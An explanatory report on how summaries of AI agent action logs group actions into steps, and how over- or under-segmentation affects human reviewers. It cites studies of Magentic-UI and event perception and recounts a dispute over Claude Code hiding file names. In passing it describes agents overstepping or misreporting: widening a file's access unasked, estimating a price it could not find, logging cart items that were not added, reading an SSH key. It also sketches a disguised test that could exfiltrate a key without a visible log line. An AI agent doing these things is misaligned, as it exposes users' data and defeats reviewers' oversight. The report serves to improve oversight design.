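# Too Many Steps or Too Few: Over-segmentation and Under-segmentation in Summaries of AI Agent Activity

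## What counts as one step, and the two ways to get it wrong

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that operates a computer on a person's behalf. It clicks, types, opens files, runs commands and sends messages until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. The software around the agent usually keeps an action log, a full record of the agent's actions in order. Each entry records one action, such as a click or a file read.

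Because the log is long, software groups consecutive actions into steps and presents each step as one line with one description. A boundary is the point between two actions where one step ends and the next begins, and a segmentation is the division of a whole log into steps. A segmentation can go wrong in two ways. Over-segmentation splits one operation into several steps, so the reader has many lines to read and may lose track of what they accomplish together. Under-segmentation combines distinct operations into one step, so something the reader would have wanted to know about may not get its own line.

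### The log and its readers

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call such a record an interaction trace, meaning a logged sequence of clicks, keypresses and similar inputs, with context such as the application and the interface element. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, they went through 30 traces by hand, some from people and some from agents, and counted 2,342 actions, about 78 per trace. The five traces from AgentSynth, a dataset of synthetic agent runs, averaged 196. Coding agents leave records of a similar size. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with 195 runs containing about 24,100 agent operations, or roughly 124 per run. These runs are longer than usual because they came from the 15 tasks with the highest action counts.

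Besides being long, a raw log can be hard to interpret, because an entry may record only a click at a pair of screen coordinates. Jiang and colleagues had a model compare the screen before and after one such click to establish that it had brought an application to the foreground. Two logs can also record different actions that lead to the same result. In an example from Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, a screen reader user presses Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user reaches by pointing.

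Products therefore show users a more readable account than the log. For example, Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a browser, runs code and handles files, lists the planned steps and describes each action under its step. When the user collapses a step, a summary replaces the action descriptions, and screenshots remain available. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies of this system and describes a tension in the design: a list detailed enough to expose errors is overwhelmingly long, but a summary of the overall process can hide errors in how the agent carried it out.

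People read these lists in different situations. A user who watches the agent can take over the browser, and Magentic-UI asks for approval before an action that the agent cannot reverse. For this user, the most important line is often the one that describes what the agent is about to do. Other users leave the agent running and come back. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to work this way, and one of them described the moment of return as "wait a second, what actually happened?" An auditor reads the list later still and may not have set the task. Jiang and colleagues name auditing as one reason to turn traces into readable accounts, since organisations will want to check how people and agents do their work. In this report, "reviewer" means any of these readers who judges, corrects or approves what the agent did.

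### Twelve actions, four steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect some receipts from email and send the totals to the accounts office. The agent does this in 12 actions. The table lists the actions and two ways of dividing them into steps.

| No. | Action | Reference (four steps) | Shorter summary (two steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the mail program | Collect the receipts | Collect the receipts |
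| 2 | Search for receipts | Collect the receipts | Collect the receipts |
| 3 | Open a message | Collect the receipts | Collect the receipts |
| 4 | Download its receipt | Collect the receipts | Collect the receipts |
| 5 | Open a second message | Collect the receipts | Collect the receipts |
| 6 | Download its receipt | Collect the receipts | Collect the receipts |
| 7 | Open the spreadsheet | Enter the totals | Share the spreadsheet with accounts |
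| 8 | Type the totals | Enter the totals | Share the spreadsheet with accounts |
| 9 | Save the file | Enter the totals | Share the spreadsheet with accounts |
| 10 | Set the file to "anyone with the link" | Change who can open the file | Share the spreadsheet with accounts |
| 11 | Write a message to accounts | Send the link to accounts | Share the spreadsheet with accounts |
| 12 | Send the message | Send the link to accounts | Share the spreadsheet with accounts |

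The four-step column is the reference segmentation, the division against which one judges an automatic summary. People usually make it. Here it gives action 10 a step to itself, because that action does something unlike its neighbours. The accounts office needed to see the file, and the agent opened it to anyone who obtains the link. Action 10 is a consequential action, a term for one that is costly or impossible to undo, or that affects money, access, private data or other people. (Action 12 is consequential as well, but its line in the reference already describes it.)

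Twelve actions have 11 gaps between them, and the reference has boundaries in three of those gaps, after actions 6, 9 and 10. The end of the log does not count as a boundary, because any method gets it right and counting it would inflate the score. *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention* (2020), which is about dividing documents into sections, leaves out the final boundary for the same reason.

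A false boundary is one that appears in the summary but not in the reference, and a missed boundary is one that appears in the reference but not in the summary. A summary with many false boundaries is over-segmented, and one with missed boundaries is under-segmented. A long summary can have both problems in different places.

Precision and recall turn these counts into scores. *Text Segmentation using Named Entity Recognition and Co-reference Resolution* (2016) gives the usual definitions. Precision is the share of the summary's boundaries that are correct, so false boundaries lower it. Recall is the share of the reference's boundaries that appear in the summary, so missed boundaries lower it.

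| Summary | Boundaries placed | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line per action | 11 | 8 | 0 | 3/11 | 1 |
| Two steps | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

One line per action is much worse than two steps by error count, with eight errors against two. It is also worse by F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, but the gap is smaller, at about 0.43 against 0.50.

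Two other measures from research on text segmentation both favour the two-step summary over one line per action. The best known, P<sub>k</sub>, slides a window along the text and checks at each position whether the two ends of the window fall in the same segment, first in the reference and then in the automatic version. The score is the share of positions where the two answers differ, so lower is better. By convention the window is half the average length of a reference segment, which is 1.5 actions here, rounded to 2. One line per action then scores 0.50, and the two-step summary scores 0.30. A successor, WindowDiff, compares the number of boundaries inside each window and gives scores of 0.90 and 0.30. The P<sub>k</sub> result is more telling because the two-step summary scores better despite a known bias against it. *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention* notes that P<sub>k</sub>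 penalises missed boundaries more than false ones.

Yet only the two-step summary fails to give the change of access its own line. A patient reviewer will find action 10 among the 12 lines, but one who reads "Share the spreadsheet with accounts" could reasonably suppose that the agent had invited one office to see one file. All four measures weight every gap equally. That may be fair for the sections of a document, where one missed break is about as bad as the next, but in an action log the actions on either side of a gap can differ greatly in what they do.

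### Where a reference comes from

A log does not come with steps marked in it, so the reference has to rest on something outside the log, and here it rests on how people perceive activity. The psychologist Darren Newtson introduced the standard method for studying this in 1973. Viewers watch a film of someone doing something and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful action has ended and a different one has begun. In his first experiment, which Newtson (1977) describes in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, he asked some viewers to mark the smallest actions that seemed natural to them and others to mark the largest. The viewers who used small units were more confident in their judgements of the person and drew finer distinctions.

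Newtson's second experiment let viewers choose the size of the units. They watched someone assemble a model of a molecule, and in one version of the tape the person did something unexpected for 30 seconds. Viewers of that version divided what came afterwards into smaller units. So the step size that suits a viewer depends partly on how closely the activity matches what they expect, which a fixed rule for grouping actions would not account for.

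Small units also tend to fit inside large ones. Zacks and Tversky (2001), in *Event structure in perception and conception*, call this a partonomy, a hierarchy of wholes and parts, and relate it to the goals and causes that hold an activity together. Hard and Recchia (2006), in *Reading the Language of Action*, measured this nesting. Forty people each watched a three-minute film of an everyday activity, such as eating breakfast or building a television cart, and divided it three times. On average they marked about 53 fine breakpoints, 22 intermediate ones and 9 coarse ones. The coarse breakpoints tended to fall close to a fine one and slightly after it. This held for 61 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, so the nesting is reliable but fairly loose.

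The ratio of fine to coarse segments varies with the activity. In *IBES*, a study of a tool for writing instructions, people divided two procedures into segments, one with a notebook and one with a pump. They made an average of 4.6 coarse and 12.0 fine segments for the notebook, and 6.1 coarse and 18.1 fine segments for the pump.

This helps only if viewers divide a film in similar ways. *The shape of action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) cites earlier studies showing that people are remarkably consistent in marking breakpoints, both with one another and with themselves on a second viewing. Annotators still disagree about exactly where a boundary belongs, as *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024) notes for the division of texts into topics.

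These findings may not carry over fully to computer activity, because the viewers watched people move about and handle objects. A person turning from one thing to another gives visible cues that a list of clicks does not. Evidence from computer logs is thinner. Two of the researchers on the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues independently labelled the same three traces, 249 actions in all, and refined their written instructions until they reached a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.79 is good, but they reached it after discussing their differences, and it covers labels for what each action did as well as labels that depend on where a segment ends.

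### Grain and error

If people can divide one activity into 53 units or into 9, the four-step reference is not the only correct division of the receipts task. It has a certain grain, meaning the size of its steps. Someone else might divide the 12 actions into "get the receipts" and "deliver the totals", with a single boundary after action 6. Measured against that reference, the two-step summary has precision and recall of 1, and the four-step division has two false boundaries.

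A 1963 study by Dickman illustrates how easily a difference in unit size can be confused with a mistake about where actions end. Dickman had people watch a film and then sort a pack of cards, each describing one small action from it, into groups that seemed natural to them. Agreement was high at some points and poor at others. Newtson's account of the study attributes the variation to people using units of different sizes within the same hierarchy of goals.

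We can therefore judge whether a summary over-segments or under-segments only after someone has settled how coarse or fine its steps should be. *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models* makes the related point that precision and recall depend on the scale used to look for boundaries. Readers differ in how coarse or fine a summary suits them.

Recent systems for reading computer traces build in the choice of what counts as one step. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues label each trace at four linked levels, from lowest to highest: the input itself, such as a click; the input's effect on the interface; the method that a run of inputs carries out; and the goal. At the method level, a new segment begins when the method, the thing acted on, or the part of the interface changes. Their vocabulary lists "open" and "search" as separate methods, so a reference at this level would divide actions 1 to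 6 of the receipts task more finely than the four-step version does.

Jiang and colleagues define two levels above the raw event. The lower level groups consecutive events that together produce one meaningful change in the state of an artifact. Action 10, which sets a file to "anyone with the link", makes such a change, so it would be its own step. The upper level groups everything that one local objective explains, from when the person or agent adopts the objective until they achieve it, abandon it or replace it. Getting the totals to accounts is a plausible local objective, and it explains both the change of access and the message. A summary can therefore follow the upper-level definition correctly and still put action 10 inside a larger step. The reviewer is just as badly informed about who can open the file whether the two-step summary is called coarse or wrong.

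### Merging actions and leaving out their objects

Part of the problem with "Share the spreadsheet with accounts" is its wording. A summary merges when it puts several actions in one step. It omits when it leaves out what the actions were done to, or with what setting. The two often occur together, as in the line "Read 3 files", which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has displayed in place of the separate reads. "Read budget.xlsx, payroll.xlsx and notes.txt" would merge the same three actions but omit nothing that matters here, so a reviewer who had not expected the agent to touch the payroll could object. A summary can also omit without merging, as when "Downloaded a file" covers only action 4 but doesn't identify the receipt.

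Precision and recall depend only on where the boundaries are, so they don't measure the difference. Suppose the second line of the two-step summary became "Enter the totals, open the file to anyone with the link and email it to accounts". The boundaries would be the same and recall would still be 1/3, but the reviewer would now learn about the change of access. A step that hides something can therefore be fixed by adding a boundary or by describing the step more fully, and it is easy to confuse a complaint about a missing boundary with a complaint about an incomplete description.

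The scheme of Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues helps prevent omissions by giving method-level labels a slot for the thing acted on, as in "add page numbers in text document". It also starts a new segment when that thing changes. Reads of three different files would therefore make three segments, which could be merged only at the level of goals. This keeps the file names in the summary but adds lines.

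### Boundaries in slightly the wrong place

A summary may have the right number of steps and still place one boundary an action too early or too late. *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* lists this misplacement as a third kind of error, alongside missing and extra boundaries. When errors are counted at each gap between actions, though, a misplaced boundary counts as one false boundary and one missed boundary.

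*Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) objects that precision and recall treat a near miss as a complete miss, although near misses mostly reflect how hard the task is. *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models* describes an extreme case in which a method that is always one sentence off scores worse than one that puts a boundary after every sentence. Researchers devised window-based measures for this reason.

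Misplaced boundaries are common in computer logs. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected 136 errors that their automatic system, MAP, had made at the level of methods. Shifted boundaries made up 38.2 per cent of the errors, merges of segments that the human annotator had kept apart made up 36.8 per cent, and splits of a segment that the annotator had kept whole made up 18.4 per cent. In the remaining 6.6 per cent, the boundaries matched but the label differed. Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore about grouping, though these figures are shares of the errors, not an error rate. Some of these disagreements have no right answer. When a user opens the "Save As" dialog and then changes the file's format, the action that opens the dialog could belong with the earlier opening step or the later conversion step.

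Near misses with the same scores can also differ greatly in how much they matter. If the first boundary in the four-step reference moves one action later, opening the spreadsheet falls under "Collect the receipts". Precision and recall both drop to 2/3, but reviewers are unlikely to mind. If the second boundary instead moves one action earlier, saving the file and giving access to anyone with the link become a single step. Both scores are again 2/3, but if the description of that step is "Save the spreadsheet", the list no longer includes the change of access.

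## The case for fewer, larger steps

A patient reader can find the change of access among the 12 lines of the receipts task. Readers are more likely to lose patience with logs of ordinary length, which have about 78 actions each, and someone who uses agents to save time may have several to read in a day. The case for larger steps is that this many fragments do more harm than the occasional merged operation. They take time to read, don't show what the agent was trying to do, and surround the few important lines with harmless ones.

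### Time spent reading

If a reviewer needs three seconds to read each line (an assumed figure), a log with one line per action takes about four minutes to read for 78 actions and about ten minutes for 196. A summary of ten steps would take half a minute. The real saving is smaller because a line that covers more actions is usually longer, but much of a raw log is repetition that a short line can cover. In actions 3 to 6 of the receipts task, the agent twice opens a message and downloads its receipt, and "Download the receipts from two messages" covers all four actions.

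The minutes matter because people delegate a task to avoid spending time on it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that when an agent's account of its work is cumbersome, people either check it less carefully or spend longer checking it than the task would have taken them. They also cite a study in which users of Cocoa, another system where people and agents share work, spent more time inspecting output than doing anything else.

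Their first study of Magentic-UI provides the most direct evidence of how people cope with a long record. The 12 participants worked for a large technology firm and knew about agents, but none had used this system. Each ran three tasks at once, thinking aloud while supervising them, then ran a task of their own and gave an interview. Nine of the 12 complained that the record's text, screenshots and plans could be verbose and repetitive, with no clear link to distinct meanings.

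The results were often wrong as well. The counts below leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Wrong outcomes | A typical or notable error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| Save a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
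| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a youth price that it couldn't find |

The study can't show that the long record caused these failures, because it had no condition that varied the number of steps alone. Everyone used the same display, which already grouped the actions into steps. Participants also had three tasks competing for their attention. The counts measure the person and the agent together, so they include failures that more careful reading could not have fixed. For example, the agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

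The errors in the table also differ in how a shorter list could have affected them. The participant with the wrong cart read the false entry and believed it, and a summary built from that entry would also have been false. The log had no entry for the agent's failure to scroll at any level of detail. The estimated price is the clearest example of an error a reviewer could have caught in the record, but a larger step called "Look up ticket prices" might have hidden it. The study is good evidence that people find long records burdensome and miss errors while using them, but weak evidence that fewer steps would have helped them find those errors.

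### Fragments without a purpose

A line such as "Open a second message" is accurate but doesn't explain why the agent opened the message. To work that out, the reader has to connect the line to the search before it and the download after it. Someone who reads one line per action therefore has to group the actions while remembering the earlier lines. This is harder for a person who has been away. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that after missing the point, "it's hard for me to go back."

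Research on memory suggests why fragments are hard to remember. *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory* (Gold, Zacks and Flores, 2017) draws on the event horizon model, a theory that people form a separate mental model of each event and find it harder to retrieve one when several are alike. Good boundaries fall where many features of the situation change at once, so each event differs from its neighbours. A boundary in the middle of an operation produces two similar steps, such as "Open a message" and "Open a second message", which then compete in memory.

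Gold and colleagues tested whether marking the boundaries helps. They showed younger and older adults three films, each about six minutes long, of one person making breakfast, preparing for a party or planting window boxes. An earlier group of 208 viewers had marked where the large events ended, which gave 12 to 19 boundaries per film. In one version of each film, the picture slowed and froze at every boundary while a bell rang and an arrow pointed to the object in use. A second version had the same cues halfway between boundaries, and a third had no cues. After watching a version with cues, viewers also saw stills from the cued moments.

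In both age groups, cues at event boundaries improved memory for the film. Cues in the middle of events also improved it, but by less. The researchers had expected the mid-event cues to harm memory for the boundaries, and they suggest that even a poor structure may be better than none. Both cued versions included stills from the film, so their viewers saw parts of it again. This complicates the comparison with the uncued version, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two cued versions in the same way.

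Other experiments found that badly placed breaks can harm memory and performance. Gold and colleagues describe a study in which Boltz inserted commercials into a television detective programme. Memory improved when the commercials fell between events and got worse when they fell in the middle of events. In another study, Zacks and Tversky taught people to assemble a tenor saxophone. People learned and remembered the task better with an interface that followed experts' divisions of it than with a plain video, but interfaces with poorly chosen divisions made performance worse.

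These results concern where breaks fall, not how many there are. Gold and colleagues used as many cues at event middles as at event boundaries, so their experiment is closer to a summary with misplaced boundaries than to one with 78 lines. Their viewers watched films, but people also perceive boundaries in written material. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* cites research in which readers of stories placed boundaries where the situation changed, such as when a character moved to another place. It is unclear whether better boundaries would also improve memory for a written log, and a reviewer who can scroll back depends less on memory than someone taking a test. The experiments are most relevant to a person who follows an agent over a long period, or who returns to it later and has to remember what it was doing.

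### One important line among many

The change of access is one line in 12. In a log of average length it might be one in 78, and the reviewer would have to notice it after dozens of lines that needed no attention. Psychologists have studied a similar problem among people who search luggage X-rays for weapons and mammograms for cancer. They call the share of images that contain a target the target's prevalence. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and changed only how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when prevalence fell from 50 to 1 per cent, their participants missed 30 per cent of targets, up from 7 per cent.

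Later experiments found the same pattern with letters, moving displays, skin lesions and road hazards. Untrained searchers can miss at least 40 per cent of targets when prevalence is 10 per cent or lower, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same problem even in trained radiologists and airport security officers. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which rarer lesions did not lead to more misses, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

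*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It explains that when targets are rare, people can still tell a target from its surroundings about as well, but they want more evidence before they report one. According to a leading theory, searchers also have a second threshold, for how long to look before giving up. Eye-tracking studies fit this idea. As prevalence falls, people look at fewer objects in each image (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*), and they are quicker to answer that nothing is there.

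Applying this to an agent's log depends on what corresponds to an image. If each line does, larger steps raise the prevalence of important lines. In the receipts task, the change of access goes from one line in 12 (8 per cent) to one in four (25 per cent). Caruso and colleagues count anything from 1 to 30 per cent as low prevalence, so prevalence would still be low in the shorter list. If the whole log corresponds to an image, prevalence is the share of runs in which the agent did something that matters, and regrouping the actions doesn't change it. Fewer lines might still help by giving the reviewer less to look through before giving up.

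Feedback is another reason for caution. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on identifying blast cells (immature blood cells) in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback on their answers. An earlier comparison of two baggage-screening studies found that the effect was stronger with feedback, which suggests that it can sometimes occur without feedback. Reviewers of agents seldom find out which actions they overlooked, so they may be less prone to the effect than people in the best-known experiments.

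The material also differs. A weapon in a crowded X-ray can be hard to recognise even when someone looks straight at it, whereas "Set the file to anyone with the link" is clear to a reader who knows what such links do. The main danger in a log is that the reader stops before reaching the line or passes over it. Part of the effect may also come from a habit of movement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some cases people get used to making the "absent" response and make it too soon. That could apply to someone who repeatedly clicks "approve", but not to someone who only scrolls through a list. A log does resemble a screening image in that it stays in view until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that this separates screening images from the brief signals in older research on vigilance.

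The rare-target experiments therefore give a plausible reason to merge the harmless lines around action 10, but not action 10 itself. The four-step reference removes two thirds of the lines and still shows the change of access, so the reviewer has less to search. The two-step summary is even shorter, but a reviewer could not find that change in it, however carefully they read.

### Why skimming is not enough

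A designer might reply that people skim long lists all the time, so a complete list takes them little effort and has the detail when they need it.

Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study were thorough, but others skimmed. Four focused on the final result instead of the record, and another four checked further only when something in the result looked unlikely or wrong. This can work when an error produces a strange answer, but it works badly for the aquarium task, where a total based on an estimated ticket price looks like any other. Participants also didn't always check when they noticed a problem. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

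When people miss targets in the search experiments, they also inspect fewer objects and finish sooner, which is much like skimming. Asking them to be more careful may not be enough. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection. That remedy was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also led to more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did reduce the bias against reporting a target, so the evidence on slowing down is mixed.

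Larger steps are also easier to skim. One participant described starting with the high-level summary and clicking into it when something looked inaccurate. That strategy requires lines that differ in meaning, so that the reader can decide which ones to open. Lines that list individual clicks and keystrokes are too similar for this. People's tendency to skim is therefore a reason to give them larger steps with the detail underneath, provided that they do open a step when they should.

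### A status line on a timer

Some displays go far beyond merging neighbouring actions. Claude Code can hand parts of a job to subagents, helper agents that may work in the background while the user does something else. According to an outside analysis from autumn 2026, a status line for these background agents sums up their recent work in three to five words about every 30 seconds. Anthropic documents a developer setting that produces one-line progress summaries for subagents, but its description doesn't give the interval or the number of words.

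Anthropic's other documents show a similar approach. According to its *Changelog*, Remote Control, a feature for following a session from another device, streams the individual operations of foreground subagents but shows only a status for background subagents, which are the default. Anthropic's *agent view* documentation describes a Claude Code screen that lists a user's background sessions, with one row for each. While a session is working, the text in its row comes from the session's recent output and changes at most once every 15 seconds. A small model rewrites the summary every few minutes during a long turn and writes a new one when the turn ends.

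This design is reasonable for someone running six agents, who mainly needs to know which are waiting for an answer and which have finished. A list of hundreds of actions would make that harder to see. Agent view puts sessions that need input near the top, and the user can press a key to see the latest output or open the full conversation. According to Anthropic, the short preview is enough most of the time.

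Updating a status line every 30 seconds can over-segment slow work and under-segment fast work, because a clock sets the boundaries regardless of what the agent is doing. The end of a turn at least corresponds to something in the work, but the end of a 30-second interval need not. If an agent spends five minutes running one set of tests, that single operation gets about ten updates. If it then does several different things within half a minute, they share one update.

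An agent could easily carry out actions 8 to 12 of the receipts task in 30 seconds. "Sending totals to accounts" would describe them fairly but omit the change of access. Gold and colleagues found that even misplaced cues can help memory, but their viewers saw the whole film, and the cues only added structure to it. A person who relies on a status line sees none of the underlying actions. In agent view, new text also replaces the old text in the row. Even if one update mentioned that the file was now open to anyone with the link, a user who looked back a minute later might find only "Sending message to accounts".

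## The case for more, smaller steps

The case for smaller steps is that users can see when a list of steps is too long, but not when one step combines two operations. If the list is too long, they can skim it or ask for a shorter one. But a user who sees "Sending totals to accounts" has no reason to suspect that the line leaves out a second operation.

### Lost time and lost knowledge

On this view, under-segmentation is worse than over-segmentation because it leaves a reviewer uninformed, while over-segmentation wastes their time. A reviewer who reads a line for every action notices the wasted time and can switch to a shorter display. But if the reviewer never learns about the change of access, they can't do anything about it, and the file stays open until somebody finds out another way.

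In practice the two losses overlap, since people also miss lines in a long list. But they can still find a missed line by rereading the list or searching its text. When steps are merged, the software usually keeps the details in the full log, but a summary like "Share the spreadsheet with accounts" gives the reviewer no reason to open it.

Some merged steps show that they are merged. A reader of "Read 3 files" knows that the agent performed three reads and that the file names are missing. The argument about lost knowledge is therefore weaker for a count like this than for "Share the spreadsheet with accounts", where it applies fully.

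What reviewers learn from an extra line is not always worth the time it takes to read, because they read the line on every run and need the information only on some. Suppose that an agent makes an unwanted change of access once in 1,000 runs. At the reading speed assumed earlier, giving that kind of action its own line adds three seconds per run, or 50 minutes of reading for each unwanted change. If reviewers notice only half of these changes, they read for 100 minutes for each one they catch. That is worthwhile if the file contains a payroll. But giving every action in a 78-action log its own line would add 68 lines to a ten-step summary, or almost 57 hours of reading over the same 1,000 runs. The frequencies are invented, but the example shows that particular extra lines can be worth reading even when a line for every action is not.

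### How Claude Code shortened its display

A dispute over Claude Code in early 2026 produced detailed accounts of what people lose when a display merges actions. The dispute concerned version 2.1.20, released on 27 January according to Claude World's unofficial release summary, *Claude Code v2.1.20* (2026). Before the update, the display listed the files the agent read and the patterns it searched for. Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, says the update replaced this with a summary line giving the number of files, and a keyboard toggle for the details. Typical lines were "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern".

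In February someone posted a critical article to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The thread, *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, received 574 points on its first day. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to the critics there as bcherny.

Cherny's main reason was that agents now do far more between instructions. When Claude Code launched, its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026, the current model often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Each conversation therefore contained more tool calls (operations such as reading a file or running a command), and users often told the team that the output was overwhelming. He wanted people to be able to pick out what mattered to them, such as file edits or particular tool calls, and ask for more detail when they needed it.

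He also pointed to the limits of terminals, the text windows in which Claude Code runs. They have little space and a single font size, and some are very slow to draw text. Several programmers rejected this reason because terminals have handled large volumes of text for decades, and some blamed Claude Code's own drawing software. The writer Gwern, who had recently watched someone use the program, objected that animations filled much of the screen and that it could surely spare some room for the files. These replies address speed and space, but not the limits of the reader's attention.

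The update probably didn't also hide the names of files that the agent had edited, though accounts differ. The release notes, Anthropic's *claude-code v2.1.20*, refer to "collapsed read/search groups", and a patch that restores the missing names covers only reads and searches. Cherny also listed file edits among the things that users wanted to pick out of the noise. However, one user complained of having to wait for the final comparison of old and new code to see what the agent had done, and Tessl, explaining why the lost detail matters, mentions files that an agent "reads, searches or modifies". Neither specifically reports that the name of an edited file disappeared.

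### What users did with the file names

The people who replied to Cherny chose to write, and many were annoyed, so the thread can't show how common their complaints were. It is better evidence of what file names are useful for, because several people described how they had used them.

Many users had relied on the file names to catch the agent's mistakes. A coding agent usually starts by reading files, and if it picks the wrong ones, it bases its later work on them. A user called steinnes had often interrupted the agent after seeing which files it was reading and supplied missing context, which saved thousands of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). Another would interrupt when the agent opened the wrong file of saved instructions. A third watched for times when the agent lost track of a fact and began searching an entire directory tree for it, although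 the user could have told it the answer.

The clearest account came from a chief technology officer who posts as btown. In a large shared codebase, files that contain the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business, and btown saw an agent follow the wrong ones at least once a day. The first three seconds mattered most. Once the file names showed that the agent was looking in the right place, btown could stop watching and move on to another task, often in a separate Claude session.

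Others described what they lost by discovering an agent's mistakes late. One estimated that the agent had spent $5 to $10 on a task by the time they could inspect the result. A researcher in a specialised academic field reported waiting five minutes for a set of changes, rejecting all of them, and then waiting five hours to try again. Nobody in the thread compared the money and time saved by catching mistakes early with the time spent watching, or counted how often they had stopped an agent that would have corrected itself.

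For these users, a summary's timing matters as much as its content. A summary that appears only when a step ends comes too late to help them stop that step partway through. Larger steps end later, so the warning is delayed further, even if the description is complete.

Security was a more contested reason. Before the update, a user called espeed saw Claude Code read an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers, and reported the problem to Anthropic on 8 January. The user wrote that they would not have known the extent of the issue without the line that showed this.

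Another user, dns_snek, objected that nobody's security should depend on spotting one message in a large amount of output and replacing the key before someone abuses it, because attention eventually lapses. The agent could also write and run a program that looked like a test but read the key and sent it elsewhere, without any visible line about reading a key. A third user accepted that file names were a poor main defence but compared them to web server logs, which a careful administrator checks even with other protections in place. This user argued that hiding the names guarantees that nobody will notice.

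The line did help espeed discover a problem, but only after the agent had read the file, so it helped with detection, not prevention. The disguised test also shows a limit of smaller steps. If the log records "Run tests" as a single action, a summary can't put the theft and the testing in separate steps.

Some people wanted the names so they could look back over a session. One of them found that Ctrl+O, the key for more detail, showed only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest required a second key. Cherny replied that drawing a long history at once made slow terminals stutter, and promised to increase the number of messages shown. Another user found it hard to keep their place after switching to the fuller view to look at one item. An auditor reviewing the work afterward would have the same difficulty, and may also not know which item to look for.

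The most serious complaint came from a screen reader user who posts as ctoth and is the chief technology officer of an accessibility company. A screen reader speaks text aloud in order. Sighted people can glance at a line or skip it, but for this user text is either spoken or "it doesn't exist." The short display left out the file names, and the fuller one added long passages about the agent's reasoning and its subagents' work, all of which the user had to hear. The old display had been usable because its level of detail fell between the two.

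This complaint supports adding a few specific words to the main list, not more output in general. The same user wrote that more text is usually bad for them because they can't skip it. Someone who listens to a log therefore benefits more than most from summaries that are short and don't depend on opening something else.

### Anthropic's changes to verbose mode

Anthropic kept the short display as the default and changed an existing setting called verbose mode, which had shown much more than file names, including the agent's reasoning. Cherny said the team had repurposed verbose mode to restore the old list of files and had moved the rest behind Ctrl+O. According to another participant, verbose mode in version 2.1.39 showed the files read, the search patterns and a token count, but not the files' contents. Cherny also promised less subagent output in the next release.

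This gave users three levels of detail instead of the two that critics had complained about, and it met the request for file names without the reasoning. ctoth asked whether the new verbose mode was the same as the old default, with only file paths spoken, and Cherny said it was.

The change also made verbose mode less useful to people who had used it for its original purpose. One user expected to have to rebuild scripts that recorded its output. Another wanted to see file names all the time and the full output occasionally, and felt that Anthropic had made both worse. The name also caused confusion, because the screen described Ctrl+O as the key for verbose output even though it was separate from verbose mode. Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed the setting.

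Several participants asked for a simple switch to show file names, and others asked for separate controls over reasoning, files, commands and subagents. One participant warned that no average setting would work, because people trust some agents and operations more than others. Cherny preferred to avoid very specific settings. More settings would help people who know what they want to see, but a new user who sees only "Read 3 files" has to learn that the names are available before looking for the setting.

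### Merged reads and missing names

Most of these complaints are about missing names. A patch described in *Show File in Collapsed Read* adds the names without splitting the merged step, so that "Read 3 files" becomes "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". The patch's description links to a request on GitHub, where users report problems with Claude Code. The request had received 184 reactions.

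The patched line would meet most of the needs users described. Someone watching for mistakes could spot the wrong file, if its name appeared while the agent was still working. Someone reviewing the work later could find a file without opening each group. A screen reader user would hear three names after one verb, which is shorter than three separate lines. After several explanations of verbose mode, one participant summed up the request as "All we want is the file paths."

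According to the patch's description, Claude Code already had the names and showed them briefly during each operation, then discarded them when the line collapsed. If the original update worked the same way, an attentive user could have glimpsed a file name but could not have gone back to it. The change would then have mainly affected people who looked away or came back later, though the people who wrote about catching early mistakes also found the new display inadequate.

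Merging steps can still cause omissions, because a line has room for a limited number of names. When the agent reads more than three files, the patched line shows the last name and the number of others. If an agent read an SSH key and then four ordinary files, the line would show only the name of the fourth ordinary file and "+ 4 more", hiding the key again. Smaller groups or longer lines would make it possible to name every file, and a rule that always names sensitive files would at least keep the key visible.

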